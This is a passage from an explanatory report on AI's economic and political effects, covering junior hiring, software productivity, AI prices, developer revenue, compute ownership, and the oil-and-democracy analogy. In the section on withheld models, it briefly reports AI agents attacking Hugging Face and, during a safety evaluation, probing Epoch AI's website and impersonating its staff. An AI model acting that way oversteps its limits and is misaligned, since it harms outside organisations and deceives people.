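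ADP's clients are also not typical of American employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources differ most in education, health and public administration. They match closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. The evidence of a decline is therefore much stronger for young office workers in those three industries than for young workers in general.

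Remote work is the main rival explanation. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer people who already know the job. It cites research finding that software engineers received 18% more feedback when they sat near their colleagues.

Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to junior workers fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, points out that the share was already down by about 5 points when ChatGPT came out, so roughly half of the fall cannot be due to ChatGPT.

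The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs that people can do from home tend to be jobs that AI can help with. The correlation between the two kinds of exposure is 0.77, which Deming compares to the correlation between the heights of parents and their children. Researchers therefore have to rely on exceptions, such as lawyers, who can often work from home but have relatively low exposure to AI, and receptionists, who usually cannot work from home but have high exposure to AI.

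When Lambert and Schindler considered AI alone, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with a fall of about 1.6 percentage points in the junior share of a firm's new hires. Once they also accounted for remote work, that fall shrank to less than 0.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. The fall associated with remote work changed less, from 1.9 points on its own to 1.6 with AI included. Firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later shifted away from junior workers by about one point more than similar firms that had not. Lambert and Schindler had no equally broad record of which firms had adopted AI.

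Brynjolfsson and his co-authors got a different result from the payroll records. When they adjusted for remote work, the 18-point decline shrank only to about 15 points. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could, and exposure to AI still predicted less junior hiring. They think the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler relied on online professional profiles and classified workers by seniority instead of age.

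Both explanations could be partly right. Firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI, perhaps because work already done through files and messages is easier to automate. Lambert and Schindler say that their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and do not rule out large effects of AI on work.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, also suggests that hiring weakened before ChatGPT. Since 2022, graduates have taken longer to find jobs with high exposure to AI, but the delays began months before ChatGPT was available.

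The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees. The institute concludes that AI is probably not the cause, because graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the gap in the payroll records also appears in occupations with few graduates, so AI could be reducing opportunities for both groups.

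### Whether AI raises output

If AI replaces workers, each remaining worker should produce more. Controlled experiments have found such gains on single tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes an experiment in which 453 professionals did writing tasks. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and assessors rated their work 18% better.

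Evidence from software development covers a longer period. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed.

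The company nearly reached its target after ten months. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with experience, doubling after about nine months. Under the strictest comparison, the gain was about 50%. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces. The company paid for unlimited use of AI and developers chose when to start, so other companies may gain less.

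When each worker produces more, a company may need fewer workers or more, depending on how much demand grows. If each developer produces twice as much and customers want 1.3 times as much software, the company needs 35% fewer developers. If customers want three times as much, it needs 50% more.

Writing more code may also not produce more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows their estimates of how much activity grew after developers adopted each type of tool: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside developers, and agents that work alone.

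| Stage of the work | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at each stage, which fits the theory that essential human tasks hold back the rest. Demirer and his co-authors estimate that the elasticity of substitution between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next is only 0.25.

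In the formula used earlier for capital and labour, this elasticity corresponds to t = −3. Suppose code and human review have equal weight and both start at 1, so output is also 1. If code rises to 2.8 and review stays the same, output rises only to about 1.24, and it could never exceed 1.26 however much code AI wrote. But if AI could also do the reviewing, and review rose to 2.8 as well, output would rise to 2.8.

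Something like this may have started at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and within months of the announcement, automated review covered more of them than human review did. The remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers did not have to undo or fix accepted changes more often. So human review may have been less of a bottleneck than the estimate of 0.25 suggests, though faults in the code could still appear later.

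Customers can be a bottleneck too. Demirer and his co-authors examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits might be larger.

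### Why older estimates may not carry over

Knoblach and colleagues reviewed estimates of how firms respond when labour becomes more expensive relative to capital, which suggest that the two have been complements. Suppose bakers' wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of ovens, and bakeries respond by using 5% more ovens per baker. The elasticity of substitution is then about 0.5. Because bakeries replace few bakers with ovens, the bakers' share of income rises.

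Such estimates come from economies in which machines needed people. Suppose a loaf costs 2 dollars to make with a baker and an oven, and 3 dollars with a machine that needs no baker. No bakery buys the machine, so an economist studying bakeries still finds an elasticity of 0.5. If a better machine then makes a loaf for 1.90 dollars, every bakery has a reason to replace its bakers. The economist could not have predicted this from the earlier data, because no bakery had yet found such a machine worth buying.

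The estimate of 0.25 for software has the same weakness. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the human bottlenecks could ease if future AI writes code that needs less review or takes over later stages of the work. Their estimate reflects how people and machines have worked together since 2022, so it is weak evidence about a superintelligent system that could do the whole job.

Present data could also overstate how much AI will substitute for workers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors point out that technology helps workers most when it creates new kinds of work, which a study of how people use AI in today's occupations will mostly miss.

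### Observations that would favour each side

A sustained fall in labour's share of income would support the view that AI is a substitute for labour, but only if other causes could be ruled out. Suppose a bakery has an income of 100 dollars, of which its bakers earn 60. If its only competitor closes, the owner can raise prices until income reaches 120. The bakers still earn 60, so their share falls from 60% to 50%, although no machine has replaced anyone. AI could also lower labour's share by reducing competition. Marciniak cites research which found that American firms investing more in AI grew faster and hired more people, but that the gains went mainly to larger firms and industries became more concentrated.

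Measuring the return on new machines would help to separate these causes, because the return stays higher when machines can replace workers. If labour's share of income kept falling while investment was high and new machines stayed profitable, even in competitive industries, that would be strong evidence that machines were replacing workers.

Wages are a more direct sign of replacement than employment. In the model by Jackson and Kanik, workers who compete with AI lose pay however many of them move to other work, so employment could look healthy while their wages fell. But pay can also fall because customers want less of a service. Falling pay for translators would be better evidence of substitution if the total amount of translation were growing.

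Some online freelancers may already be in this position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one platform where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. These findings match Jackson and Kanik's model. Freelance pay can change with every job, though, so it may react much faster than salaries.

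The evidence on salaries is mixed. In the payroll records, base pay has changed little with exposure to AI for both young and older workers. These figures leave out bonuses and shares, and because employers are often slow to cut pay, they may stop hiring first. Lambert and Schindler cite a study by Azar and colleagues, based on CVs and job advertisements, which found that average wages fell by 4.5% at exposed firms and starting pay for junior jobs by 6.3%.

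Rising pay for people who do what AI cannot would support the opposite view. If human review remains the bottleneck in software, companies should compete for good reviewers and pay them more. If AI learns to review code well, reviewers' pay should level off or fall.

The most important sign for the long run would be capital that can reproduce itself with little labour. On Forethought's podcast, Trammell discusses how to measure this. Suppose 100 robots and 50 workers can build 20 robots a year, and the owner adds another 100 robots but no workers. If output rises only to 22, labour is still limiting production. If output rises to 40, the number of robots can grow by 20% a year without more workers, as long as there are enough materials and energy.

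The share of a new robot's price that goes to wages, including wages at every supplier, measures how close robots are to reproducing themselves without human labour. This is a better measure than whether the robot factory has staff, because a factory with none might still rely on suppliers that employ miners, chip engineers and electricians. If the share fell from 60% to 5%, robots would be close to reproducing themselves.

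Software is the nearest example so far of AI replacing labour. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests at the company He et al. studied, and AI companies use similar tools to build their next models. But people still make and install the chips those models run on.

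## Whether income and access stay with the developers

Innovators have usually kept only a small part of the value of their inventions. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

Nordhaus looked at profits and productivity across American businesses outside farming, rather than valuing inventions one by one. If innovators kept most of the gains, profits should rise a lot when productivity improves, but he found only a weak effect. He estimated that innovators initially kept about 7% of the gain from an innovation, and that this share then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up.

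Suppose an invention is worth 100 dollars a year to society forever. The inventor earns 7 dollars in the first year, 5.60 dollars in the second and less than 1 dollar a year after ten years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the total benefit is worth 1,100 dollars today, and the inventor's share is worth about 26 dollars, or 2.3% of the total.

An AI developer's share of the gain could be above or below this average. If competitors caught up so quickly that the inventor's share shrank by 80% a year, the inventor would keep 0.8% of the gain. But if a holder with no close rival began with half of the gain and lost only 5% of its share each year, it would keep a third. An AI developer can keep its model on its own computers and sell only the answers, so rivals can't take the model apart the way a carmaker can take apart a competitor's engine. The developer could also refuse to sell the answers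 and use the system to enter its customers' businesses.

A small share of an invention's value could still make a company extremely rich. If a superintelligent system added $50 trillion a year to world output, 2% of that would be $1 trillion. Nordhaus also counted only the extra profit from innovation, not the ordinary return on capital, so the owners of data centres could receive much of the world's income even if developers kept almost none of the value of their inventions.

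### The price of a fixed level of ability

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and scored 33% on a test of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024, a model called Phi 4 cost 12 cents per million tokens and scored 53%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on this test fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and levels of ability, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

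*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), from MIT FutureTech, reports lower figures. The price of a given test score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. The paper measures the cost of completing a whole test, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a model uses five times as many, the cost of an answer only halves. The data also start in April 2024, so they miss the earliest price cuts.

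Some of the fall in prices comes from competition and some from better technology. Anyone with suitable hardware can sell the use of an open-weight model, which leaves sellers little room to charge more than their costs. Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of these models to estimate that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, better algorithms cut the cost of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. A monopolist could also benefit from those algorithms, but it would not have to pass the savings on to customers.

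Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that AI was becoming 13 times cheaper each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices adjusted for ability fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of roughly 10% to 59%. Zhu used the list prices of models across the market, not just the cheapest ones. The average price per token rose slightly, so the whole saving came from better models. Half of it came in two months when developers released models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini, and adjusted prices did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu had little data on the cost of completed tasks and could not establish that it had fallen.

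| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to early 2025 | Price per token of the cheapest model with a given score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2024 to 2025 | Cost of a whole test for the best-value models | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cost of completing tasks, since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Zhu, January 2025 to July 2026 | List prices across the market, adjusted for ability | 1.7-fold |

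People who are happy with last year's ability can now get it very cheaply, but those who always want the newest model may save nothing. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a test, regardless of the score, had stayed flat or risen because people were using larger models that reason for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* similarly argues that new, harder tasks are expensive at first, but the cost of a fixed ability then falls fast.

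Whether access to an older system is good enough depends on the task. A patient with heart failure would benefit from a drug that a year-old system designed, even if a newer system could design a slightly better one. But a company that trades shares using the year-old system could lose money every day to competitors that have the newest one.

### Who gets the difference between the cost and the price

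Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that when the best models succeed at tasks at the limit of their ability, they cost about 3% of what a person would. If a person charges 1,000 dollars for a task, the AI would cost 30. Models fail at these tasks half the time, so including failed attempts would double the cost to 60 dollars if they were equally expensive. As with the heart drug, most of the saving would go to customers if several companies competed, and to the developer if it had no rival.

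A powerful seller could charge less where people are poorer. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, recommend this for AI systems. The company in the heart-drug example might charge 1,000 dollars in rich countries and 50 in poor ones, and still cover its production cost of 20. But it would have to prevent people from reselling the cheap pills. It could also raise the lower price later, unless it had a rival.

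The leading developers currently have close rivals. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that consumer hardware can run models as good as the best models from about a year earlier. On tests of professional work such as tax and corporate finance, as little as 3 percentage points separate the top 15 models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

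This is good evidence that no developer has a monopoly on today's abilities, but weaker evidence that many companies could build a superintelligent system. Models with similar test scores can differ more on long projects, and the companies that publish open-weight models could stop doing so.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The company disclosed these figures because it plans to sell shares to the public. The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. The first quarter's revenue and operating loss are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

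| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth since previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | 132% | $1.7 billion loss |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | $1.0 billion profit |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | $0.6 billion loss |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but most of it came from accounting changes, so it is a poor measure of how the business is doing. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a report that $72.4 billion of the loss in the first half of the year reflected the company's rising valuation rather than money it had spent.

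OpenAI's figures are less certain because it has not published comparable accounts. Its chief financial officer said annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, but OpenAI has not confirmed the number.

Developers do not keep most of this money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, almost 59 cents for every dollar of revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Zuckerman wrote in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that both companies seemed to struggle to make a profit. Seven large American technology companies that invest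 heavily in AI now make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index, up from just over a fifth in 2022. Investors seem to expect much of the income from AI to go to these established companies.

The developers earn their revenue with relatively few employees. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and had earned more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous year. Over twelve months, its revenue had grown by about 1,200% and its staff by about 170%. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found in May that Anthropic and OpenAI earned more per employee than any large public technology company. This is consistent with the idea that a developer can be rich and need few workers, although the chip makers and builders who supply it employ many more.

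The planned sale of shares would let more people receive part of Anthropic's income but give them little control over the company. Its seven founders will keep 50.1% of shareholders' votes, and a separate trust will appoint most of the board.

### Who owns the data centres

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI. That is more than Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. Most developers therefore rent compute from a few very large companies. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, which all have their own AI products or models.

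Marciniak explains why this favours companies that are already large. A company with its own cloud business can reserve scarce chips for itself, spread its costs over many services and add its model to software that millions of people already use. Open-weight models and rented compute help newcomers enter the market, but these newcomers still depend on the same suppliers. A cloud company can be a developer's supplier, investor and competitor at once.

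More data centres should make AI cheaper to use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. But if the same few companies own the new capacity, their total income could rise even as prices fall.

Large data centres are also concentrated in a few countries. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that about 75% of the computing power in their data was in the United States and 15% in China. Their list covered only a fraction of the world's systems and is more than a year old. A newer comparison suggests the gap remains wide. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

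People elsewhere can rent this compute over the internet, but the government of the country where it is located can stop them. In November 2026, the United States restricted China's remote access to advanced chips.

### Systems that developers held back in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations that maintain important software. They could then repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar model.

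OpenAI withheld some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities rather than the whole model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company named it as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest in its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would be able to use the model's full cyber abilities. Google also limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon in September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

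The developers made these decisions themselves. Their caution was reasonable, since OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face. In October, agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but got no private data.

But restricting a system gives an advantage to whoever can use it. A small software company that competes with Amazon might have needed to check its products just as much, but had no access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had to choose among companies that included its own suppliers and competitors. An independent body with published criteria could make such choices fairer, but there would still be few users.

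If other developers catch up within months, this advantage and the protection are both temporary. The organisations with early access have a few months to repair their software, after which attackers may be able to use an open-weight model with similar abilities. If nobody catches up, the advantage and the protection last as long as the holder wants.

OpenAI's approach leaves most of a model's abilities open to the public, but it could be harder to apply to a superintelligent system, because a system that understands the human body well enough to design a heart drug might also be able to design a poison. The system's holder could sell the drug without letting people use the system. That would spread the medical benefit, but the holder would still decide which problems the system works on.

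### Whether AI research by AI would widen a lead

A developer could increase its lead if its AI helped it build better AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The company did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

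These results are compatible. Suppose AI eliminates 26 days of work from a 100-day research project. The project still takes 74 days, so research is only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to eliminate half of the work to double the pace, and 90% to make it ten times as fast.

The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to the pace. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, but researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and judge the results. In October, Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research. In November, it tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

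Suppose AI eventually doubles the pace of research, and a leading developer reaches that point four months before its rival. In those four months, the leader does eight months of research at the old pace, while the rival does four. The lead therefore grows from four to eight months of research at the old pace. Once the rival's research doubles in speed too, both developers move at the same speed, and the rival is still only four months behind on the calendar.

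A rival that stays the same number of months behind the leader can still fall further behind in ability as progress speeds up. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a rival four months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leader can. If it doubled every month, the same rival could complete tasks only one-sixteenth as long.

The delay could also grow longer. Competitors can now study published research, use the leader's products and hire its staff, but secrets would be easier to keep if AI did nearly all the research. Competitors would also need enough compute for their own experiments and might have to rent it from the leader.

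## Whether citizens keep a say when the state needs them less

A government that could fund itself with taxes from a few AI companies would depend much less on its people. No government is in that position yet, but many have relied on oil revenue. The prediction of an intelligence curse relies on this comparison, so its strength depends on whether oil money makes governments less answerable to their citizens.

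### Oil and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of the economy. After allowing for income, religion, earlier form of government and other differences, he found that countries that relied more on oil were less democratic five years later. In Nigeria and Kuwait, fuel exports were worth about 45% of the economy in 1995. Ross's results imply that this reliance lowered each country's score by about 1.5 points.

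Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the idea that democracy suffers when a government does not need its people. Farming employs many workers and most of the income goes to private sellers, whereas oil production employs few workers and much of the income goes to the state.

Ross suggests that a government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends their money. It can also buy support with public services, or pay for more police and soldiers. But the link between taxes and democracy is disputed. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

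A ruler who buys citizens' support can make them much better off without giving them any power. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, under a sultan whom citizens could not vote out.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil countries may differ from others in ways that researchers cannot measure. A country might have had a powerful monarchy long before anyone found oil there. They therefore followed individual countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only 8 seemed to become less democratic as their resource income grew, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. Ross's own estimate of oil's effect also lost statistical significance when he looked only at changes within each country.

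### Why the two methods disagree

Suppose country A scores 30 out of 100 for democracy and country B scores 50. A then discovers oil. Thirty years later, A scores 40 and B scores 80.

A's score rose by 10 points after the discovery, while B's rose by 30 over the same period. If A would otherwise have made the same progress as B, oil left its score 20 points lower than it would have been. Comparing only the final scores could overstate the harm, because 20 points of the 40-point gap existed before the discovery. Looking only at A could suggest that oil did no harm, because its score still rose.

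In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) argue that Haber and Menaldo made the second mistake when they looked at the 53 countries one by one. Many oil countries became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil made much more progress. This criticism applies to only part of Haber and Menaldo's study, because they also ran tests that compared the two groups.

Andersen and Ross also object that most of the long period provides little evidence about oil. Only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until governments took over their countries' oil industries, mainly in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that these takeovers raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

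Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they calculated how likely a country was to become democratic in a given year:

| Oil produced per person each year | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| More than $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| More than $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to whether a country became democratic. At the rates seen after that, a country with little or no oil would have a 56% chance of becoming democratic over 22 years, compared with 29% for a country that produced more than 100 dollars' worth per person.

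The size of the effect is uncertain. If it began after 1980, an extra 2,618 dollars of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it began after 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross also acknowledge that they cannot prove the takeovers caused it.

Other research mostly links oil to less democracy. Lall found that several influential studies had left out countries with missing data, which were more often dictatorships. Once he corrected for this, their results showed that oil has hindered democracy, but only since the 1970s. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined earlier studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy overall, though the link varied by region and institutions. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect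 on any of three measures of democracy.

The effect may also fade as oil production declines. Among 36 countries whose oil production had peaked, democracy scores were flat in the ten years before the peak and rose in the twenty years after it. Income from AI might never decline in this way.

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became a danger to democracy when its profits started going to governments. AI profits now go mainly to private companies, so a government could fund itself from them only by taxing or owning those companies. Sharing AI income through the state could therefore make the state less dependent on its people, while making them richer. If the profits stay in private hands, however, the owners could use them to influence the government.

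### Norway and democracies that already exist

Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, more than sixty years before it found its first large oil field. It had little corruption, reliable courts and a press that scrutinised the government. Its parliament later put much of the oil money into a public fund.

Other democracies besides Norway have coped well with oil. Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) argues that oil helps dictatorships survive, a narrower claim than the one he made in 2001. Some studies find that oil makes existing democracies more stable, while others find no such benefit.

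But Norway's government never stopped needing its people. Oil provides about 30% of its revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia, so it still has to get most of its money from other sources, including taxes on wages and spending. Fuel exports were worth only 13% of the Norwegian economy in 1995. Norway's experience suggests that good institutions can manage a large oil income, but we can't infer from it whether they would survive if the state had almost no use for its citizens' work.

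Venezuela is a less encouraging case. It relied much more on oil than Norway did, and its democracy broke down in this century. But oil was only one of the causes, and the country had held competitive elections for about forty years, from 1958, before the decline began.

### How people won the vote

Most citizens of today's democracies can vote because earlier generations won that right. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites gave more people the vote because they feared revolution.

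The elites could have offered money instead of the vote, but workers had little reason to trust such an offer. Suppose workers are organised enough to threaten a revolution in only one year out of ten. If the rich promise them 20 units of income a year, workers can expect to receive it only in the years when they pose that threat, an average of 2 units a year. If they have the vote, they can help set taxes every year, including years when they could not stage a revolution.

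The economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this theory in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), using data on European countries from 1820 to 1938. Nobody can directly measure how much a government fears revolution, so they used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries as a proxy. An uprising in Paris could frighten the rulers of Prussia, but a change to Prussian voting law was unlikely to have caused the uprising. They found that governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events nearby, and found little support for the rival theory that economic development brought the vote. However, a foreign revolution can also spread democratic ideas, so fear may not explain the whole effect.

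The riots of English farm labourers who broke threshing machines are a closer parallel with automation. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Violence* (2015), Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that areas with more of these riots within 10 kilometres were more likely to elect pro-reform politicians in 1831. Parliament extended the vote the next year. The threat of violence from workers whom machines had replaced therefore helped to change the political system. But the reform mainly benefited middle-class men, and most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

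Fear of revolt does not explain every extension of the vote. Women in New Zealand won it in 1893 after a campaign of mass petitions, when no revolution seemed likely.

Carvalho thinks that fear of socialist revolution also led rich countries to create welfare states, and that elites will want to undo such reforms once they no longer depend on the public. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory gives some reason to expect the vote to outlast the threat that produced it, since workers valued the vote because it would last. A government that wanted to abolish elections would still have to fear the public's reaction, but automated police and soldiers could reduce that fear.

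### Conscription and taxes on the rich

Extending the vote did not immediately lead to high taxes on the rich. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared how much inheritance tax rates rose between 1816 and 2000 in countries that extended the vote and countries that did not, and in countries that raised mass armies and countries that did not. They found strong evidence that mass mobilisation for war led to heavy inheritance taxes, but little evidence that extending the vote did.

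Their explanation is that conscription changed people's sense of what was fair. If poor men had to risk their lives while factory owners profited from the war, the owners should at least pay more tax. The United States raised its top rate of income tax from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

An army of drones would not create this argument for taxing the rich, because no one would have to serve in it. Scheve and Stasavage's results therefore suggest that people could keep the vote and still find it harder to win high taxes on wealth. But they studied taxes on the rich, and voters can also support pensions and health care that ordinary taxpayers fund. People might also find new arguments that taxing the rich is fair, for example that AI companies trained their systems on everyone's writing.

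### How far the comparisons reach

Judging by oil states could lead us to underestimate the danger of full automation. Their rulers still need some workers and soldiers, and they sell oil to countries whose economies depend on human work, so a ruler who treats people badly may lose foreign customers. If machines did nearly all the work in every major economy, and also guarded the ruler, these limits on rulers would be much weaker.

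Being needed has never guaranteed people a say. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work there, but they cannot vote. Employers can send home workers who cause trouble and hire replacements. Workers have leverage only if they can organise and are hard to replace.

The oil studies could also exaggerate the danger to countries that are already democratic. Many oil states were dictatorships when the money arrived, so their people had to win rights from rulers whose oil income let them refuse. Voters in an automated democracy would already have elections, courts and a free press, and could vote for taxes and legal protections before the government stopped needing their work. The evidence on existing democracies gives some reason for optimism, but none of them has gone through full automation.

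### AI companies in American politics

Voters' existing rights would protect them less if AI companies gained too much influence over elected officials. Several of these companies and their investors are already trying to influence American elections and laws.

In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future opposes many state rules on AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. Meta set up its own committees to support state politicians who favour the industry.

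Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more regulation of AI. It also endorsed SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI had asked California to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead. President Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to shape regulation to its own advantage. Disagreement among the companies gives the public some protection, because each side has a reason to expose the other. But the companies could still agree to oppose a tax on all of them.

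Companies also lobby officials directly. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, much of it on matters other than AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million.

Political spending does not always succeed. Much of the technology industry wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California and New York both passed AI safety laws that year. But in December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the industry got part of what it wanted without a vote in Congress.

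These efforts also suggest that elections still matter to AI companies, which would have little reason to spend so much on candidates if elected officials could not restrain them. But these sums are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's $20 million donation was less than 1% of its 2025 revenue.

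## Taxes, payments and public ownership

Governments usually tax wages more heavily than income from capital. Suppose a country has an income of 100, and its government takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income. If workers earn 60 and owners earn 40, the government collects 24. If automation changes the split to 20 and 80, it collects only 18, just as more people need its help. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) cites the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood on this problem and expects that governments would need new sources of revenue.

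### Taxes on consumption, land and inheritance

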